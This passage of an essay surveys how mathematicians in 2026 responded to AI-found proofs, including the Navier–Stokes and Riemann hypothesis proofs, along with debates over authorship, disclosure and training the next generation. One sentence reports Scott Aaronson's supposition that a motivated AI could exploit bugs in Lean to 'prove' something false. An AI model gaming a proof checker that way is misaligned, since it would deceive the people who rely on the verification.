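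Choosing and wording a problem can also give the model information. Ho asked GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that an algorithm "genuinely does always yield three cycles". He had already tested the algorithm up to m = 2,000, so the statement was very likely true, and the model could concentrate on a proof. With most open conjectures, nobody knows whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. This was the case with the Navier–Stokes problem, so OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

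Discarded runs are harder to see. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in one run, it has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent runs. A company could truthfully report that the successful run took one prompt and no human help, even if that run had to be picked out from 19 failures. Lean can identify the correct proof if each run produces a formal one. Otherwise, a person or another model has to read 20 plausible arguments and find the correct one.

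OpenAI replies that its models are general and its proofs meet the usual standards. The Washington Post reports that Sébastien Bubeck said the unit distance proof needed no human input and came from a general model that OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned for mathematics. During the August dispute over credit, a spokesperson told Scientific American that OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of its results. The company had also published Lean proofs of all ten results.

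If the model is general, its success is less likely to depend on special preparation for one problem, and a complete proof is correct however many attempts failed before it. But outsiders can't tell from either point how often the model fails.

### Whose name goes on the paper

Mathematicians normally expect a paper's authors to understand its argument, to have checked it themselves and to take full responsibility for its content. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, restates this norm in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The 2026 papers on AI results vary widely in how closely they follow it.

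Knuth named his note *Claude's Cycles* and ended its main part with "Hats off to Claude!", but he is its only author. He could explain everything he presented in it as proved for odd m. His reference list gives a web address but no author for GPT-5.4 Pro's 14-page proof. However, the note includes Ho's prompt and links to a record of the whole interaction, so readers can see what Ho and the model each did.

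Alman and Vassilevska Williams put their names on the 3SUM paper, although Claude had discovered the central algorithm. They had rewritten and strengthened the proof, so they could take responsibility for it as authors usually do. Ben Green also separated responsibility for a text from credit for its ideas when he disclaimed originality for his version of the Landau–Siegel proof.

OpenAI puts its own name on its papers. The research institute MIRI (2026) cites the unit distance paper under OpenAI's name and the companion paper under the names of nine mathematicians. The announcement of the October release is also under OpenAI's name. Naming the company makes it clear who should correct a mistake, but not who chose the problem, who checked the proof, or whether anybody understands the proof.

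The same OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". That is hard to accept for papers that nobody yet understands, since those standards include understanding the work. Fournier-Facio responded that a company doing high-level research should follow the same academic standards as everyone else.

Alpöge credits Claude by name for particular ideas and says he discovered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis while "working with Claude". He also thanks 17 people, including Sumner. He admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, so he doesn't meet the traditional norm either, but readers can learn more about his part from this account than from a company's name alone.

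### The advisory group's recommendations

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that an independent group (AGMAI) would advise it on how to publish such results. OpenAI had first approached some of the members about setting up an external board. According to AGMAI, they decided instead to form their own group of nine, which includes Tim Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten.

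In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, another member, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer (2026), addresses doubts about the group's independence. He says that the members are unpaid and that nobody else takes part in their conversations. They have accepted confidentiality requirements but no other limits on what they can say in public. The Institute for Advanced Study provides technical and legal support.

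The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published its recommendations on 29 September. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Its other recommendations assume that the companies will continue anyway.

If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to post a paper, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should do more:

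- search the literature for related ideas, cite them and write each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper
- deposit the papers in a repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of computing
- formalize the proofs as far as possible
- explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve

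The group also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding these results. It wants existing nonprofits to distribute the money, so that neither the companies nor the group decides which efforts to support.

Guo differs on one of these points. He wants mathematicians to disclose what AI tools did in their work, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, but normally to avoid advertising a particular product. That makes sense when a paper's human author can defend all of it. When a company releases a proof that nobody understands, the model's name matters more because outsiders need it to compare results or repeat a run.

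OpenAI published its October release a week after the recommendations and said it had drawn on them. It didn't stop testing internal models, and it followed the other recommendations only in part. It released prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results and didn't explain how it had chosen the problems. In the announcement, it called the model only "an internal frontier model" and gave computing use as an average.

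OpenAI also put the papers in its own GitHub repository, with rules for revising and citing them, and said it was still looking at alternatives run by the mathematical community. The group had wanted better citations and clearer writing at the time of release, but OpenAI promised them for future releases. OpenAI also promised to fund workshops and conferences, which is closer to what the group asked for, but it didn't say whether an outside institution would distribute the money.

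The recommendations are meant for every AI company, and Anthropic's record is mixed too. The 3SUM paper fits the group's first case well, because two mathematicians understood the proof and published it under their own names. That arrangement began before the group made its recommendations, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic was following them. Anthropic also kept using internal models on advanced problems, and one of these models found the core 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October. The company disclosed how many tokens the run used and provided a Lean proof, but people understood only parts of the argument.

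For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge posted a complete Lean proof on his own website without an ordinary paper. He also gave an unusually personal account of how he and Claude had found it. The Lean and Mathlib communities prepared the separate statement file for Comparator, a job the group assigns to the company. The group asks for results as soon as possible and for readable papers, but Alpöge couldn't yet provide both, so he published the proof first. Five days later, Anthropic's researchers released the shorter Lean proof with explanations.

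## How mathematicians' attitudes changed during the year

### Knuth revises an opinion

In 2023 Knuth asked ChatGPT 20 questions, then decided to leave research on such systems to other people. His 2026 note on Claude's rule for odd m, which is one of 760 similar rules, begins "Shock! Shock!" He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about "generative AI" one of these days, and he called the result a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving".

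Over the following week he added the news about the even case to the note, then asked readers not to write to him about the subject any more and to work with one another "without putting me into the loop". Although he had changed his mind about what AI can do, he wanted to get back to *The Art of Computer Programming*, whose stories he felt much more qualified to tell than stories about language models. He did tell the story of the cycle problem again in December, in a lecture at Stanford.

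### Spring: a milestone and a declaration

Three days after the first version of Knuth's note, Avigad (2026) argued in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that AI could now prove research-level theorems, both in ordinary prose and in formal languages. He urged his colleagues to keep up with the technology and to think about how it would disrupt their work. Most people were still not very worried, and none of the mathematicians whom Quanta Magazine interviewed for an April article expected AI to replace them.

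The unit distance proof in May impressed people whom earlier AI results had not. Tim Gowers wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of a top journal, as Scientific American reported. Daniel Litt, one of the specialists who checked the proof, called it the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). This implies that he found the earlier results, which would include Claude's rule for odd m, interesting mainly as a sign of what might come next.

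OpenAI had given these mathematicians early access to the proof, then asked for and published their comments. The comments are therefore informed, but they are poor evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. Not all of them were flattering, though. Melanie Matchett Wood complained about missing references.

On 2 June a group of scholars published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, with recommendations for mathematicians, academic institutions, governments and industry. According to the University of Edinburgh, the group wants commercial users of AI to meet the standards expected of academic research. Michael Barany, a historian of mathematics at the university who took part in the discussions, said that conversations about values and institutions can affect a field as much as conversations about theories.

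The official bodies responded cautiously to the declaration. According to an overview by National Taiwan University, the International Mathematical Union acknowledged it on the day it appeared and supported further discussion. The European Mathematical Society did not respond until August, when it also supported discussion but declined to endorse the text formally. *Nature* agreed with the declaration in an editorial.

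At a Stanford symposium in May, one speaker suggested that people might soon be able to outsource thinking but not understanding, because "You have to do the understanding for yourself," according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*. Many mathematicians would fall back on this argument later in the year.

### Summer: giving up, joining in and changing jobs

Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, called the unit distance counterexample a "spectacular solution" in May, according to The Washington Post. By August he had stopped working on Erdős problems, which had been a kind of contest with a long history. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. He isn't hostile to AI, and he expects many, maybe most, good mathematicians to use it.

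Wouter van Doorn works for a customer service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics about ten years ago. In 2024 he took six months off work to do research, partly because he thought he was still better at mathematics than an AI and didn't know how long that would last. He wanted to finish his projects while they could still be his own work.

Two years later he said that language models "are clearly better at thinking and doing math than I am" and that AI should get most of the credit for many of his recent papers. He still enjoys the work, and compares himself to someone who plays the piano for pleasure and has no use for a machine that plays it better. He takes a model's idea, tries to understand it, and then writes a simpler, more general proof. People he met through Bloom's website now invite him to think about problems with them, whereas he used to struggle alone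 in his room.

Alon and van Doorn disagree about what was worth valuing in mathematics before AI, not about what AI can do. Solving an Erdős problem used to be an achievement because so many good mathematicians had failed, and AI has made it much less of one. AI has also made it easier to enjoy understanding a proof, particularly for people with no colleagues nearby to ask.

Thomas Bloom used ChatGPT to write the code for his website in 2023, when help with the mathematics itself still seemed far off. In May 2026 he wrote that "AI is helping us to more fully explore the cathedral of mathematics". By August he was complaining about long AI-written papers that no human had read. He blamed users who lack the background to verify a proof and ask their AI to check it. Terence Tao, who had been one of the most active people on the site, stepped away from it to get work done.

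Jacob Tsimerman's move from academia to OpenAI attracted the most attention. He had tried and failed to find a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, and in May he called the model's proof "a really impressive piece of work". He announced the move in July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Alon noted that several first-rate mathematicians had made similar moves. He thought they did so partly for money and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is".

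Litt became more worried as the results improved. In early August, leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss what would be left for human experts if AI overtook them. In an article about the meeting, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Litt saw a chance of a future without any good mathematical research, in which human expertise is "totally lost". Less than three months earlier, in May, he had been excited by one result. These views are compatible, because a model that produces results worth reading could make it seem pointless to spend ten years learning to produce them.

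The strongest reply that summer was that mathematicians had been rewarding the wrong thing. In a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, which McBurnett quotes, Tao asked his colleagues to care less about who proves something first and more about "proof digestion". By this he means explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs, and eventually finding for each theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". In August, Collas (2026) made the same point more bluntly in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writing that theorems are "the residue of the work, not its product", and that the product is human understanding.

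This position was easier to defend than the claim that AI still couldn't do the hard parts. Another August essay, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), called current models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". For solving open problems, that judgement was out of date a few weeks later.

### September: an answer that taught little

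On the day of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tristan Buckmaster called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", according to Scientific American. Deep Blue was the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

Two weeks later, specialists who had tried to read the paper were less happy. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard of the University of Oxford, who had found it very difficult "to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who has worked with Tao and Google DeepMind on AlphaEvolve since January 2025, said the paper was "not written for humans". He thought the proof could help the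 field after serious rewriting. A reader couldn't yet tell which parts were important, which were routine and how the ideas might be useful elsewhere.

All of them believed the theorem, but knowing only whether the equations can break down is of little use to a specialist in fluids. Buckmaster hopes that understanding the equations more deeply will give researchers new tools for complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on an aircraft's wings. Those tools would come from the proof, but he called OpenAI's paper "terribly written".

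He was nearly as hard on the papers that he and Alpöge had rushed out. In November they published a stronger Navier–Stokes result, and Tao found that paper readable only in a technical sense, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. The complaint also came early. Two weeks is not long for 166 pages of new analysis, even well-written ones, and NPR sensibly included "so far" in its headline.

Maynard also complained that the decisions of the humans involved had turned the episode into a "scrappy, messy battle", when it could have shown how well people and AI can work together. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Maynard, published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Ten days later, OpenAI announced its arrangement with the advisory group AGMAI, which would have no say in how fast the company pursued new results.

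Like Buckmaster, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) compared mathematics with chess. In *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog, they asked whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. The comforting answer is that people kept playing chess after 1997 and learned from the machines, as Fortune (2026) had pointed out in July.

Few governments pay thousands of people to play chess, and Fortune noted that the public may not want to subsidize mathematicians to play either. It reported that federal funding for mathematics research in the United States had fallen by about 72% because of cuts to the National Science Foundation. PhD admissions at top research universities were down 15% in the autumn, for the second year in a row. AI gives defenders of the budget cuts a new argument, although it didn't cause them. Some people welcome a less professional mathematics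 because they think AI opens the subject to everyone. Van Doorn's experience supports their view, although his salary comes from elsewhere.

### Reactions to the October release

On 5 October, the day before OpenAI published 722 papers, two members of MIT's mathematics department argued that the profession should give up its "ownership culture", in which a mathematician's standing depends on priority and a list of publications. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) observe that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, so a list of papers no longer shows much about its author. They propose relying more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring when hiring people and training students.

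Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected what the website's hosts called the community's "gut feeling". Contributors signed with only their names, so a reader couldn't tell a student from a professor. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu woke up on the last day of a Chinese national holiday to find many messages containing the same file. He saw "almost all the major open problems in my field" in its section on group theory. He had expected such a day, but perhaps a year later. Some people still insisted that the problems solved in their own fields weren't so important, and Wu wrote that he had already passed that stage.

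Roman Sauer had a more personal reason to be surprised, because OpenAI's model used one of his own tricks in its solutions to two problems that, in his view, "could not be farther apart". The trick is to replace a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up, with a related object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. The model used both papers, and Sauer called its solutions deeply creative.

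Sauer concluded that mathematicians shouldn't retreat to whatever they currently regard as human qualities in mathematics. If they define their role by having ideas, or by having taste, their job shrinks once a model can match them in that quality. He wants his colleagues to "radically expand our view of what a mathematician is and does", but he doesn't say what to add. His own trick is a good example of the danger, because on 5 October a mathematician might well have listed the ability to carry an idea into unexpected places as a human quality.

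Nicholas Williams wrote that "the end goal must always be human understanding". He pointed out that mathematicians also have to understand a subject and work out what the good conjectures should be. He admitted that something had ended, because the ability to solve problems used to set mathematicians apart. He found this sad for people like him who enjoy solving them.

Sauer's warning applies to posing good conjectures, a skill that models may acquire as they acquired the skill of proving them. Understanding is different because it is a goal as well as a skill. Even if a model understood all of number theory, a person who wanted to understand it would still have to learn it. The harder question for Williams is how many people society will support to understand mathematics once it no longer needs them to find the proofs. He could answer that somebody has to understand mathematics to use it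 and to decide which questions are worth asking. That is plausible, but it might require far fewer mathematicians than there are now.

Henry Wilton was angry. He cares a lot about more than a dozen of the problems on OpenAI's list, and he expected that just checking and digesting those proofs would take months. His main argument is that open problems are a shared resource, which mathematicians built up "over decades or even centuries". The problems are valuable because mathematicians agreed to value them, and they give a field its structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. In his view, a company that solves hundreds of them at once uses up this resource for its own publicity and leaves the people who built it to deal with the results.

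He added that OpenAI named no authors, sent nothing to journals and didn't disclose its failure rates. He also found it unjust that the company's models had learned reasoning from papers mathematicians had made freely available.

Wilton is concerned about how fast problems are being solved, which is a separate matter from whether solutions are good for mathematics. People pose problems in order to see them solved, and good solutions lead to new problems. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, for example, led to a new result about sums and products within days. A field can absorb and use one such surprise, but mathematicians had no time to prepare for hundreds. A small example of what Wilton fears is Alon's decision, some months earlier, to stop working on Erdős problems because they had lost their value for him, even though most were still open.

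Henry Bradford's chief feelings were "disorientation and bewilderment", and he worried most about young researchers. It takes years to become good enough to contribute anything new. People made that effort because a modest first result could lead to a thesis, then a job, and then better results. If a model can produce the modest results in an hour, a bright student may have no reason to start. Bradford still hoped AI would enrich human understanding, but he thought mathematicians first had to agree on a realistic path for a young scholar.

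The possible loss of a generation of mathematicians is perhaps the most serious of the worries, because the other positions depend on having trained people, both to understand the mathematics and to take on a broader role. Experts who are already trained can digest AI proofs for another 20 or 30 years, so the damage would be slow to appear and hard to repair.

### Whose opinions these are

Quoted reactions show which positions people hold and how they argue for them, but not how common each position is. OpenAI chose who saw the unit distance proof early. The contributors to Proofs and Prompts were self-selected, and people with strong feelings are more likely to write in within two or three days. Indifferent people rarely write essays about the subject, and journalists tend to prefer vivid quotations, though The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have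 mixed feelings* did mention indifference among the reactions in the summer.

Tang and Zhao (2026) interviewed a dozen members of Harvard's mathematics department about two weeks after the October release for *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching*. The mathematicians disagreed about the implications of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution and about how to use AI in their work. Some were concerned that AI proofs lack proper citations and explanations, as Wood had been in May. Wood told the reporters that AI should increase human understanding and that people shouldn't let knowledge "only be stored in machines".

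Figures on the use of AI don't show how attitudes changed either. Jin and colleagues surveyed preprints and counted how many authors disclosed using AI, but they didn't ask how those authors felt about it. Alon and van Doorn both expect or practise such use, yet they feel very differently about it.

### Two reports from institutions

By late October some mathematicians had moved from reacting to making recommendations. Thirty-two of them, from universities, government and industry, met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Their recommendations appear in the *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA).

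Several of these recommendations would put ideas from Tao's summer lecture into practice. The participants want universities to change their incentives because the value of different kinds of scholarly work is shifting quickly. They want publications to include databases, interactive work and exposition, and they want large collaborations to credit everyone who takes part. They are more conservative about formal proof, which they say should "supplement existing mathematical practice", and they want experts in each subject to guide how the shared libraries are built. Four weeks later Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that existed only in Lean.

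The most practical advice concerns hiring. Applicants for academic jobs usually submit a research statement describing their past work and future plans. According to Quanta Magazine, the participants, who are senior mathematicians, suggest that departments "may consider allowing research statements without any mention of future research plans". A five-year plan to work on a problem is of little use if a model may soon solve it.

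The participants also ask universities and funders to give priority to students and early-career researchers, which is Bradford's concern. An earlier meeting, in September, dealt with this group in more detail. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) lists 24 participants who drew up recommendations for doctoral programmes, among them Litt, Wood and Gómez-Serrano. Litt was responding to the fear he had expressed in August.

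The October participants admit that many of the changes they propose would temporarily make more work for professors. Judging candidates by conversation takes longer than reading a list of their papers, and the same professors are supposed to digest the AI proofs. It may be even harder to carry out the recommendation that academia, industry and government form lasting partnerships "guided by the mathematics community", because OpenAI had just declined to let its own advisory group influence the pace of its research.

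The Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, based in Cambridge, England, published a report in the same month on how AI is affecting pure and applied mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, it sets out opportunities, risks and ways to reduce the risks. Yu's (2026) slides for the Academy's working group in May, *How do we articulate the role of the mathematical sciences in AI?*, instead stressed what mathematics can do for AI. She argued that mathematics explains AI and sets its limits, and that making AI trustworthy is fundamentally a mathematical challenge. She asked whether mathematicians were making this case strongly enough. The question is still fair, but most people in the field were no longer asking it by October.

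### Living with AI proofs

Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who is 64, had spent decades trying to prove that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. Many number theorists of his generation worked on this problem because the Riemann hypothesis seemed too daunting to attempt. OpenAI's October release contained a proof. Granville told Quanta Magazine in early November that seeing it was "quite emotional", in some ways more so than seeing the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, "because it's what I really tried to do". He said the many theorems that would have followed if such zeros did exist were "all moot now".

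His reaction shows that a mathematician can care more about a result he or she had hoped to prove than about a more famous one. The October release contained hundreds of results, and each may have mattered to someone as much as the Landau–Siegel problem mattered to him.

Bryce Kerr, who has a model guide him through AI papers, compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. The model has the advantage of being available for every question, but it may be worse at explaining where an idea came from and which attempts failed. A human author can usually explain these things, while a model that didn't write the paper has to guess.

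Quanta Magazine reported that the race to be first was giving way to a race for the shortest and simplest proof. This is close to what Tao had asked for in July, and it happened within weeks. AI also helped simplify the proofs, as it did with Ben Green's version, while the people involved mostly chose what to simplify and judged when it was simple enough. The new versions therefore don't support the idea that AI will find proofs and people will digest them.

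Tao's own view changed considerably over the year. In late 2025 he was still describing AI's successes as scattered among many unreported failures. In an October 2026 interview quoted by McBurnett, he said that mathematics was moving to "an industrial era" in which it would be done on a much larger scale. He saw something romantic in the old heroic age, when Andrew Wiles could spend seven years in an attic working on Fermat's Last Theorem. He said that exciting new things were now possible, "but some things are being lost".

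Some mathematicians have chosen not to use AI. Etingof and Gerovitch call them "AI-vegan mathematicians" and ask colleagues to respect their choice. Chu (2026) reports in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* that the phrase came up again at an MIT panel with Buckmaster, Michael Hopkins, Bryna Kra and Jacopo Borga. These mathematicians can still understand and enjoy mathematics as much as before, but avoiding results that others obtained with AI will be much harder, because thousands of later theorems may depend on those results.

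### After the Riemann hypothesis

MIT published its account of the panel on 20 November, the day on which Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The evening before, somebody at a dinner had asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls answering that one couldn't be sure of such things any more. He woke up to the news. (The title is a joke about a dismissive name for language models from 2021.)

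Aaronson bet on the first day that the proof would stand, because no AI result with a Lean proof had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had. Lean has had bugs, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit them to prove something false, but he saw no sign of that here. Independent checks over the following days supported him.

He also predicted that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. He thought this would probably take years, since people "move only at biological speeds", and he wondered how many more such results would arrive in the meantime. Alex Kontorovich took a similar view, accepting the theorem but saying that he still had to work to understand it. In September many mathematicians had been annoyed at believing a theorem without learning from its proof, but by late November this was starting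 to look normal.

When Aaronson told his nine-year-old son that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved, the boy said he wasn't even surprised at this point. Aaronson suspects that only people who grew up in "the human math era" can be surprised by such things.

Kit Yates, a mathematician who writes for the public, first heard of the Riemann hypothesis at school. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the news of the proof to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has disappeared, and that the other landmarks may soon follow. Alpöge's understated sentence about having discovered a proof with Claude sent shivers down his spine. Like Tao, he thinks that producing new mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck.

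Yates calls the Riemann proof a possible "Move 37" for mathematics, after a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake and later admired it. The comparison fits the shock the proof caused but not yet what came afterwards, because Go players could study that one move and learn from it, whereas the proof was 17 million lines long when it appeared. Buckmaster's comparison with Deep Blue, whose win showed which player was stronger but explained little, was closer to the situation at the end of November.

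*Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for the Netherlands by Brune and van Erven (2026), adopts the account in Tao's lectures of a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Journals, careers and prizes developed when correct proofs of hard theorems were rare, so they reward people for finding them. Brune and van Erven want people to remain responsible for understanding a result, judging its value and vouching for its correctness. When they published the draft, a week after the Riemann proof was announced, nobody could yet explain that proof in full.

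As of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute was still discussing whether to pay a million-dollar prize for a proof found with AI. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (Forshaw 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).
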